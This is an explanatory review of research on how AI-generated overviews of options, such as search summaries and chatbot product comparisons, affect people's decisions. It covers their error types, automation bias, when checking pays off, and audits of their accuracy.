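# How AI-generated overviews of options affect people's decisions, and how people check them

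## What a generated overview is and what counts as a good decision

An AI-generated overview of options is a text or table, written by a large language model, that sets out several options or considerations for someone who has to choose. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. The options may be headphones, flats, treatments or positions on a tax. People used to gather this material themselves from shop pages, reviews, leaflets and friends. Many now start with a generated summary, and some read nothing else. Google says more than two billion people read its search summaries. According to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), hundreds of millions of people use the chatbot ChatGPT to find and compare products.

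Researchers study whether people choose better or worse with a generated overview than without one, under what conditions they follow an overview that is wrong, and whether they notice errors or gaps. The studies come from computer science, psychology, medicine and marketing, and they use terms differently; "omission", for example, has three different meanings.

### The forms

The most widely read form appears above web search results. Google's AI Overview answers a query in a few lines or paragraphs, with links to web pages meant to support the answer. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. They received an overview for 13.7% of all the queries and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. These overviews appear without users asking for them, and Xu and colleagues suspect that many readers do not realise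 a machine wrote them.

Chatbots compare products in response to a user's request. When someone types that they need a dog costume, ChatGPT shows a few products with pictures, prices, short descriptions and sometimes a label such as "Budget-friendly". OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* warns that the model generates these labels and that nobody has verified them. "Budget-friendly" may mean only that reviewers often mention good value.

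A comparison table puts options in rows and attributes in columns. An attribute without a column drops out of the comparison, even though the table looks complete. OpenAI's shopping research tool produces a similar comparison. It asks about budget and intended use, searches for a few minutes, and returns a buyer's guide with top products, key differences and trade-offs. The "deep research" modes of chat assistants write longer reports after an extended search. These reports can run to many pages with dozens of citations, which leaves room for more options and caveats but means that a full check takes a lot of work.

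Whatever form an overview takes, the reader usually ends up with a short list. Marketing researchers call the few options that a person seriously compares before choosing the *consideration set*. The short list a model returns, the *generated set*, can replace it. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) describes a renter who gives an assistant a budget, a number of bedrooms and a preferred commute, and gets five addresses back. The renter can compare those five with one another but not with flats the assistant left out.

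### How a system makes one, and where it goes wrong

A system has to find material, select from it, compress it, order it and phrase it. These steps tend to cause different kinds of damage, but real systems blur them, and it is often impossible to tell from the finished text which step caused a fault.

The material in an overview comes either from the model's training or from documents the system retrieves when the question arrives. Google's search system retrieves pages from its index, and the model writes from those. The model also generates extra search queries, a technique called query fan-out. For a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds, it may search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. ChatGPT's product results use both sources, drawing on data from merchants and other third parties as well as on answers the model produces before it looks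 at any search results.

A *factual error*, meaning a false statement, can enter at this step if the source is wrong or out of date. For example, OpenAI notes that a merchant's new price may take time to reach the chat answer. An option that none of the queries brings up is also lost here, unless the model recalls it. The wording of the question can also skew the material the model writes from. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), which describes an early version of the company's conversational search, says that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may get different answers.

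Most *omissions* arise during selection. An omission is an option, drawback or condition that matters to the choice but is missing from the overview. Some omissions are deliberate and well meant. For example, ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes for a user who once expressed a dislike of clowns, though OpenAI admits that the user might have been open to them.

The selection must also meet the user's stated requirements, and a recommendation that breaks one is a *constraint violation*. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) gives the example of a parent who needs a car with six seats for at most $20,000, either an SUV or a minivan. A model might record the six seats correctly but then search for five, and so could recommend a five-seater, which is a constraint violation. It might also narrow "SUV or minivan" to "SUV only". Every car it suggests could then meet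 the request, but the parent would never hear about the minivans, which is an omission. Both errors happen while the model is turning the request into criteria. Hallak and colleagues distinguish 19 such failure modes, from inventing a fact about the user to ranking options against the user's stated priorities, because each calls for different evidence and a different repair.

Factual errors and constraint violations also call for different checks by the reader. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish a factual error, which contradicts the source, from a constraint violation, which can report the source faithfully and still recommend something the user had ruled out. Suppose an answer correctly states that an installer is free in three weeks and books that installer for someone who needs a lock fitted within one week. Because the answer matches the source, the reader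 has to reread their own request to find the problem.

An overview shortens pages to sentences, and conditions and exceptions are the first details it drops. It can also mix up who said what. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), a study of news summaries from the AI features of the browsers Edge, Comet and Chrome, traced the largest share of inaccuracies to such mix-ups, in which "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y". Wholly invented claims were rare by comparison. In a product comparison, a similar mix-up would credit one vacuum cleaner with another's battery life.

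An *unsupported claim* is a statement that its cited source does not back up, though it may still be true. Xu and colleagues found an overview that listed the ticketing site AXS as selling tickets for the Coachella festival, while the cited pages named only other sellers. An unsupported claim differs from a contradicted one, as when an overview put the Artemis II spacecraft in orbit around the Moon but the cited pages described a flyby. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's medical overviews, reports a more worrying case of an unsupported claim. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction. The audit counts statements with no citation separately, as uncited, because there is no source to check them against.

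Xu and colleagues label a claim in an overview "omitted" when no cited page mentions it. Their figures for omitted claims therefore measure what overviews add to the cited pages, not the options they leave out.

The order of options matters because readers tend to assume the first one is the best. The order a model chooses may be partly accidental. Hallak and colleagues gave the small model Llama-8B pairs of cars, once in each order, and in 94 of 367 trials it both times picked whichever car came first.

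Finally, phrasing can produce a *framing shift*, in which the overview changes the source's emphasis or tone without introducing a false statement. A drawback that took up half of a review may get only a subordinate clause in the overview. Google says its conversational search may similarly make two things look equivalent when someone asks for a comparison, even if they are not. Phrasing can also add unsupported claims. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) looked at summaries of scholarly search results by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and raters objected to phrases such as "which may provide contextual insights". The prompt had told the model to relate each result to the query, and the model guessed when it had no evidence of a relation. Some summaries also left out a search result.

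### What makes a decision good

Decision quality is how well a choice serves the chooser's own goals, given the options that existed. A researcher studying renters would therefore judge each choice by what the renter wants in a flat, not by what the researcher would like, and would compare it with all the flats that were available, including any the overview left out.

The cleanest way to measure the quality of a decision is to compare it with a known right answer, such as the correct diagnosis in a case that doctors have already settled. Everyday choices seldom have one, and a mismatch with an answer borrowed from elsewhere does not by itself show that a model's advice is worse. For example, replies to a request on a shopping forum might suggest a Toyota Sienna while the model suggests a Honda Odyssey. For this reason, Hallak and colleagues define good advice more loosely, as advice that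 meets the user's firm requirements, rests on accurate facts about the product, and makes a defensible trade-off among the user's preferences.

The second measure is how many of the user's stated requirements are met. OpenAI scores its shopping tool by the percentage of products in a response that satisfy the user's conditions, such as price, colour and material. This measure doesn't require a theory of what the person values, but a flat can meet every condition and still be a bad choice. When Lo gave the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna lists of 120 New York flats, only 1.8% of its recommendations broke a requirement. Yet for 39% of its recommendations, the same list included another qualifying flat that was at least as good on rent, commute and bedrooms and better on at least one of them. Economists say that the other flat *dominates* the recommended one. Dominance is a useful test because it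 doesn't require deciding how many dollars a minute of commuting is worth.

Most real choices do involve that kind of trade-off, and then only a weighted score will settle them. Each option gets a score on each attribute, and each attribute gets a weight based on how much the chooser cares about it. An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the attribute's weight. The loss from a decision is the best available option's total minus the chosen option's total. Lo uses a weighted score only as a secondary check, because a critic can always say that the researcher made up the weights. Experimenters can do better by asking participants for their weights before showing them an overview.

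Satisfaction and confidence are not on this list, although many studies report them. People can judge their satisfaction only by what they saw. Lo gives the example of a renter whose assistant passes over a cheaper and closer flat. The renter notices no error but pays more rent every month. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 180 people received prepared answers to everyday problems such as choosing a car or planning a trip. When the assistant first asked clarifying questions, participants were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a stated requirement.

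Satisfaction may well predict whether someone will use a tool again, but that measures the tool's popularity rather than the quality of their decisions. Confidence is no better a measure of decision quality. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes an experiment in which background explanations made people significantly more confident in their own judgments even when the explanations were incorrect.

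### Three flats

A small example shows how these failures differ. A renter is choosing among three flats, each scored from 0 to 10 on rent, commute and size. Higher scores are better, so a high rent score means a cheap flat. The renter cares most about rent and gives it a weight of 0.5, with 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for size.

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Size | True total | Total if B's commute appears as 5 | Total under weights 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 |
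|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 8 | **6.8** | 5.6 | 6.05 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | **7.35** |

Flat B is the best, with a weighted score of 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.8. None of the three flats dominates another, so their ranking depends on the weights.

Suppose the overview gives B's commute score as 5 when it is 9. B's total drops to 5.6, so the renter takes A and loses 6.8 − 6.4 = 0.4. A smaller error would have done the same harm, since B falls behind A once its reported commute score goes below about 7.7. Reporting A's commute score as 0, a much larger error, would have done no harm because B would still rank first. An error harms the reader's decision only if it changes which option ranks first, so the number of errors in an overview is a poor guide to the harm it does.

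If the overview leaves B out instead, the renter again takes A and loses 0.4. This time every sentence in the overview is true, so checking each claim against its source would reveal no errors. The renter would find B only by searching outside the overview.

The overview may also include all three flats with correct scores but dwell on price, in its opening line and in its praise for C. If that emphasis moves the renter's weights to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, C comes first with 7.35, and the renter loses 6.8 − 6.2 = 0.6 by the original weights. This is the largest loss of the three, even though the overview makes no false statement and leaves out no option. The renter will probably be pleased with C, having judged it by the new weights. Those weights may in fact be better, if the overview drew attention to something the renter had underrated. A score on the original weights can't settle this, but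 asking the renter for their weights again a week later, once the emphasis has faded, might.

If the renter had made a size score of at least 5 a firm requirement, recommending C would be a constraint violation whatever its total score.

### Reliance and its failures

*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the model's output. *Trust* is an attitude, and the two can change independently. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, clarifying questions made participants accept more answers without changing their general trust.

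*Overreliance* is acting on the output when it is wrong, as the renter does who takes A because of the mistaken commute score. *Underreliance* is rejecting output that is right and would have helped. A renter who distrusts a correct overview and takes A anyway loses the same 0.4. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. Measuring it takes two numbers, the share of correct answers a person accepts and the share of wrong answers they reject, because someone who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Researchers need wrong answers to measure the second, so they often deliberately add a mistake, called a *planted error*, to the output and see who finds it.

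Grading people by whether the output turned out to be right can seem unfair. Passi and colleagues quote a thought experiment in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure of the answer and follows the AI in one of the rare cases where it is wrong. Judged by the outcome, this is overreliance, even though following the AI was clearly a sensible strategy. Judging people by their strategy is a better guide to how they should behave, but it assumes they know how accurate the system is on questions like theirs, and with a general-purpose chatbot they rarely do. They can still *verify*, that is, take some step to find out whether the overview is correct and complete, but checking takes time and many people skip it.

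*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of searching for information and weighing it oneself. Psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s described two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt, like a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no prompt came, like a pilot who overlooks a fault because the warning light stays dark. This third meaning of "omission" refers to what the user fails to do. If an overview omits flat B and a renter therefore never looks for it, the renter has committed an error of omission, which is separate from the omission in the overview.

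Much of the research on reliance covers only the first kind. Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance is often described as a matter of commission, and the usual measures reflect this. *Agreement* is the share of cases in which the person's answer matches the AI's. The *switch fraction* is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The *weight of advice* is how far they move towards the AI's answer. For example, someone who guesses a price of 100, hears 140 and settles on 120 scores 0.5 for moving halfway. All of these measures compare the person's answer with a definite piece of advice, so they can't be applied to a flat that the AI never mentioned.

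Agreement measures also fit poorly with prose, because people can adopt one part of an answer without the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether someone who accepts a model's argument but not its recommendation has relied on it. Suppose the overview recommends A but stresses price throughout, and the renter, now thinking mostly about price, picks C. The agreement measure would count this as rejecting the advice, even though the overview influenced the choice.

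## Why people accept what they have not checked

The renter who takes flat A because the overview misstates flat B's commute could have caught the mistake by opening B's listing. Psychologists studied why people skip such easy checks long before language models existed, mostly by watching pilots and students work with automated aids. Some attribute it to inattention, some to misplaced trust, and others think checking often isn't worth the trouble. These explanations lead to different expectations about overviews, and most of them account better for people accepting a wrong number than for people failing to notice that a flat was left out.

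### Pilots and their aids

In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire with an automated checklist that listed the wrong engine to shut down. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) report in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that 75% of the pilots followed the checklist, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

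*Automation*, a report to NASA by Mosier's colleague Linda Skitka, compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Eighty students flew a simulator with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

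| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |
| Correct responses, the 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |

The aid helped on average but did harm when it failed. Students who had it missed about 40% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it caught nearly all of them using the same gauges. The aided students got almost the same number of events right as the aid itself, which was right on 88. If overviews work the same way, the quality of people's decisions will depend on the model's accuracy, and people who read a wrong overview will do worse than people who read none. That harm could go unnoticed in an experiment that reports only an average, particularly if most of its overviews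 are correct.

The students put the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain these results. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but people can off-load responsibility to an aid without thinking highly of it.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways of following a faulty aid. In *weak* automation bias, a person doesn't look at the evidence that contradicts the aid, while in *strong* automation bias, the person sees it and defers to the aid anyway. Putting the source next to the claim should correct weak bias but not strong bias.

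Skitka used written scenarios to test whether people in the simulator had failed to look or had looked and discounted what they saw. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They read how reliable the computer and the gauges were, then chose an engine to shut down. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 other students, gave −0.01. With both readings in front of them, the students in the plane scenario mostly followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look.

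This is decent evidence that the bias is weak, but the test was easy. The students weren't busy, had nothing at stake and, unlike readers of overviews, knew the reliability of each source as a percentage.

Divided attention may be one reason people fail to check. For *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, and a share that switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at spotting the malfunctions it missed. The researchers call this decline *complacency*. When monitoring was the only task, people spotted malfunctions very efficiently,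 whichever system they had. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day gets answers of fairly steady quality, so on this account they should check less as the months go by, especially while doing something else.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. They found both in experts and novices. But Lyell and Coiera, in a 2017 review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, also found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer on scans or interpreting heart traces. Reading a chatbot's table of vacuum cleaners is usually a single task too. The simulator results may therefore exaggerate how much distraction matters there, and removing distractions probably won't make people check the table.

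Telling people to check doesn't do much. Skitka ran a simulator study with 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and neither did a second crew member. Students told that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Those told that they must verify followed 3.31, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. A lesson about the typical errors people make with automation reduced the figure to 2.59. Nothing Skitka tried reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, and the published account by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gives the same result. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with Skitka's finding, since students who had the lesson still followed more than 40% of the wrong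 instructions.

A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes looks a lot like the "Verify" prompt, and there is little reason to expect it to have a larger effect.

A warning that describes a specific kind of mistake might make readers reject more false statements but, going by Skitka's results, it would not help them find a flat that the overview left out.

A sense of responsibility may do more than instructions to make people check. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpits. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, so it may just mean that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared.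 If readers of overviews have similar false memories, surveys will overstate how often they check, and records of their clicks will be more accurate.

### When checking pays

Skipping a check can also be a sensible decision. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain. They put this in words, but a simple inequality makes the logic easier to follow. Checking pays when

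p × d × L > c

Checking an overview is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the overview contains an error that matters, d is the chance that a check finds it, L is the loss if nobody finds it, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose the wrong laptop would cost someone $200, a check finds half of all errors, and the time it takes is worth $5. If p is 0.09, the check is worth 0.09 × 0.5 × $200 = $9, which is more than the $5 it costs. If p is 0.02, the check is worth only $2. The break-even point is p = 0.05.

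This has an odd consequence as models improve. Suppose 1,000 buyers in this position all know p and check only when checking is worthwhile.

| Chance of an error (p) | Do they check? | Errors that get through | Losses | Cost of checking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | Yes | 45 | $9,000 | $5,000 | $14,000 |
| 0.06 | Yes | 30 | $6,000 | $5,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.04 | No | 40 | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
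| 0.02 | No | 20 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

When the error rate falls from 6% to 4%, more errors get through because all the buyers stop checking, but they are still better off overall. Real buyers differ in their stakes and patience, so checking would decline gradually, but the share of errors that people catch should still fall as models get better. A low share therefore doesn't prove that people are being foolish. For the same reason, an experiment with errors in half of its overviews may make people more careful than they are at home, if they notice how bad the overviews are.

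Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. In some conditions, a highlighted line showed the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

When the suggested route was not highlighted, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting it made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the hardest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone. Writing the same route out as directions ("left, up, right") removed this benefit. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In an exploratory condition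 with 15 people, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

In these studies, the written directions most resemble an overview. They contained everything a person needed to find the mistake, but the person had to match each word to the maze. Checking a paragraph against a link at its end takes similar work. The comparison is imperfect because every maze had one right exit and participants had practised with feedback, which gave them some idea of how often the AI was wrong.

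Chatbot users have to guess how likely an answer is to be wrong, and their estimate can fall even when the actual risk doesn't. People who rarely check discover few errors, so they conclude that errors are rare and check even less. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that citations, tidy structure and a confident tone also make a model seem more reliable, and that people may take its agreement with their own views as a sign of accuracy.

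Much of the loss may also fall on other people. If an employee picks software for a team and bears only $20 of a $200 mistake, the break-even point rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The employee would check only if the overview were wrong more than half the time, although the team would want a check if it were wrong more than one time in twenty.

Skitka's simulator study is harder to fit into this theory. Students overestimated how often the aid failed and could check it by glancing at a gauge, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Glancing may be hard for someone busy with a joystick, but the theory explains nothing if any failure to check counts as proof that checking was hard. The theory is useful for predicting how behavior changes, since people should accept fewer wrong answers when checking becomes easier or mistakes have worse consequences.

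### Doubting the right statements

People who read critically still have to decide which statements to doubt. Signal detection theory separates two things that affect how well they do this. *Sensitivity* is how well a person's suspicions distinguish false statements from true ones. The *criterion* is how suspicious a statement must seem before the person rejects it or looks it up. Someone who knows a lot about batteries will have high sensitivity to false claims about battery life. A cynic may have the same sensitivity as a trusting reader but a lower criterion, and so catch more false statements but also doubt more true ones.

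When errors are rare, most suspicions turn out to be groundless, so it makes sense to act only on strong ones. Suppose a reader's suspicion follows one bell curve for true statements and another for false ones, with the two curves 1.5 standard deviations apart, and that missing a false statement is ten times as bad as doubting a true one. If 9% of statements are false, a reader who sets the best threshold for acting on suspicion catches 77% of the false statements and doubts 22% of the true ones. If 2% are false, the best threshold is higher, and the same reader, who is just as perceptive, catches only 38% and doubts 4% of the true ones. Even people who read every line should therefore miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This effect is separate from the decision not to check at all.

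The theory also gives a way to judge attempts to help people tell true statements from false ones. If a warning makes people reject more true statements as well as more false ones, it has probably only shifted their criterion. If it had improved their sensitivity, they would reject more false statements but no more true ones.

Automatic warnings are also less reliable when errors are rare, because a larger share of the warnings are false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, note that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automation, and that they often occur because designers failed to consider how rare the problem was. For example, suppose a tool flags 90% of false statements and 10% of true ones. Out of 1,000 statements, 20 of them false, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 98. About five in six flags would be wrong, and a reader who noticed this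 would have good reason to stop looking at them.

### Answers that are easy to check

An AI system can make its answer easier to check by showing something alongside it, but how much this helps depends largely on what it shows. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld think it matters much less, for a single decision, whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer.

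Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle. Finding a way through a large maze is slow, but following a line someone has drawn is fast. If the AI draws the line, a person can quickly accept the correct answers and spend their effort on the mazes it got wrong. Even an inaccurate AI can be useful when its answers are this easy to check. In one of their examples, an AI classifies images with only 10% accuracy, but people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with it, because the AI solves a tenth of the cases and the person gets 80% of the rest.

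Many explanations don't give readers enough information to tell whether the AI's answer is correct. For example, an AI that judges whether film reviews are positive might highlight the words in the review that influenced it most. A reader who sees "the special effects wowed me" highlighted might find that reasonable and accept that the review is positive, even though its last line calls the film terrible.

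Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies to see when a person and an AI together beat either one alone. The pair did so in all five comparisons where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation made the answer verifiable, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's answer and confidence score were enough without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published, and some of the calls are close. For example, they count written arguments about a long text as verifiable in one study, where people could interact with them, and as unverifiable in another.

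A variation on the maze is closer to choosing between options. The maze has three exits, and the person has to decide which is nearest. If the AI names an exit and draws only the route to it, Fok and Weld expect this to help very little, since the person still has to work out the other two routes to check the answer. Drawing the shortest route to each exit should help a lot.

A recommendation for the "best" flat poses the same problem. A link to the flat's listing lets the renter confirm the rent, but not that the flat is better than the others. To judge that, the renter needs the same facts about every flat, in a form that is easy to compare. Source links should therefore be more useful for catching factual errors than for catching poor recommendations. Some parts of a recommendation can't be verified from any document, such as whether a shorter commute is worth $50 a month to a particular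 renter.

### Noticing what is missing

When an overview leaves out an option, nothing on the page looks suspicious. Checking is also less worthwhile than in the earlier cases, because the renter has to search again from scratch. If the overview has left out a better flat, say a new search has a 30% chance of finding it, and finding it would be worth $200. If the search takes $20 worth of time, it is worthwhile only when the overview leaves out a better flat more than a third of the time.

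In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people respond to incomplete lists. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. One of theirs covered the reasons a car might fail to start, with a final branch for all other problems. When the researchers removed some of the main branches, people should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems", but they did this far too little. The researchers describe them as "quite insensitive" to what was missing.

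They also found that people gave a cause more importance when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Adding more detail had only small effects. Similarly, a comparison table that has one column for comfort but separate columns for purchase price and running costs might make money seem more important than if those costs shared one column, even if everything in the table is true. Experimenters could test this by splitting a column.

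People can't check an overview against a complete mental list of what matters to them. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) asked people to write down what mattered to them in a decision and later showed them a longer list. People had left out objectives that they then recognised as important. A renter who forgets about noise won't notice that an overview has no column for it, but an overview that mentions noise may remind the renter that it matters. Whether people choose better with an overview could depend heavily on whether it adds considerations they had forgotten or repeats those they typed in.

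In *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) distinguish noticing that an AI has made a choice from judging whether the choice was right. Most design guidelines help people undo a choice they dislike, which doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed the choice. Glassman encountered this problem when searching Google for how the chance of twins changes with a mother's age. An early version of Google's generated answers gave rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for several age groups over 35. A second box on the results page seemed to confirm these numbers, but both boxes had taken them from the same website.

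Glassman opened the page and found that the figures covered only women who had used assisted reproduction, where doctors often transfer several embryos at once. The page also gave a rate for women under 35, which was higher still. Without that figure, a reader would naturally assume that younger women had fewer twins. Every number in the answer was correct, but there was no sign in it that the numbers applied only to assisted reproduction.

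Another search went better because the results disagreed. Glassman looked up how much folate to take during pregnancy and found two doses, one ten times the other. The gap was so large that Glassman looked at both pages and learned that the higher dose was for pregnancies at higher risk of a particular birth defect. Glassman had not known to ask about that. These are two anecdotes from one searcher, but they suggest a prediction that an experiment could test. People who see two conflicting overviews should find more omissions than people who see two that agree, even if both pairs leave out the same facts.

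Habits from ordinary conversation may make gaps in an AI overview harder to spot. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves unsaid. If a friend who knows a flat well doesn't mention damp, it is reasonable to assume there isn't any. A reader who treats a chatbot like that friend will make the same assumption when the chatbot doesn't mention damp.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can cover several causes of such errors, and that training won't fix all of them. A renter might miss flat B because they trusted the overview, because another search would have taken an hour, or because it never occurred to them that the list was incomplete. Lowering the renter's trust would help only in the first case. A second AI that looks for omissions could help in the other two, but as Glassman and colleagues note, someone would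 then have to check what the second AI had left out.

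## Audits of how accurate and complete overviews are

The more often overviews are wrong, the more harm people do by not checking them. Researchers estimate the error rate by collecting many overviews and grading them against the pages they cite, known answers, or criteria written by experts. Their main figures differ widely, partly because the studies count different things.

### Claims and the pages behind them

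Every day for 40 days, Xu and colleagues ran the searches trending in the United States on Google. They collected 7,583 overviews and the pages they cited. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then split each overview into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own. For example, it split an overview about the 2026 NFL draft into 13 claims, including the dates and city, the start time of the first round, and three of the four channels the overview listed.

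The model compared every claim with the full text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

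The bottom three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. In most cases, no cited page mentions the claim.

Two people checked samples of the model's work. Of 1,379 claims it had extracted, 24 were faulty, and it had missed about one in six of the facts in the overviews. The checkers disagreed with two of 100 labels, both of which were too lenient.

The 11.0% figure is probably too high. The researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites, and about 60% of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted came from overviews that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. One reason weather overviews also did badly is that the forecasts on the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers' software read them.

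The 2,609 contradicted claims are more worrying. At most 35% of the overviews contained one, and fewer if some contained several. Most would not change anyone's decision. A wrong release year for a film rarely matters, for example, but a wrong broadcast channel matters to someone planning to watch the draft.

This audit provides little evidence about recommendations. The researchers instructed the model to discard opinions, advice and recommendations, so a sentence such as "this is the best vacuum cleaner for pet hair" would not have counted as a claim. About half of the searches were about sport, and only 23 of the overviews were about shopping. After the researchers removed a search about live product availability, the support rate for shopping overviews was 86%, among the lowest of any topic.

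Readers also can't assume that the audit's findings apply to the particular overview they see. When the same search produced an overview on two different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and the cited pages were mostly different too. Trending topics change quickly, so some of this variation is expected.

### Questions with known answers

For *The New York Times*, the AI company Oumi tested Google's overviews with SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI built to test language models. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model generated the overviews, and repeated them in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February.

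Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if it contained other mistakes. It therefore also tested whether the links supported everything in the overview. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether the answer was right and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported each claim (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews that Oumi could assess this way, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong.

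The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% under Gemini 2 to 56% under Gemini 3. According to Webb's breakdown, these are shares of all answers, including wrong ones, from only 158 searches. Among correct answers alone, the share without full support rose from about 42% to about 60%. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance, even in a sample this small. However, Oumi included only overviews whose links all pointed to specific passages it could find, and these overviews may not be typical.

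In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson rejects the results, saying that Oumi used one AI to grade another, that the benchmark is full of errors, and that its questions don't reflect what people search for.

The first two objections probably don't change the findings much. People at Oumi checked HallOumi's judgments on 25 accurate overviews and found few mistakes, though 25 is a small sample. Google has its own corrected version of the benchmark, with about a quarter of the questions, and Webb notes that Gemini models' scores on it are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. Mistakes in the answer key might therefore explain some of the 9% error rate, but probably not most of it.

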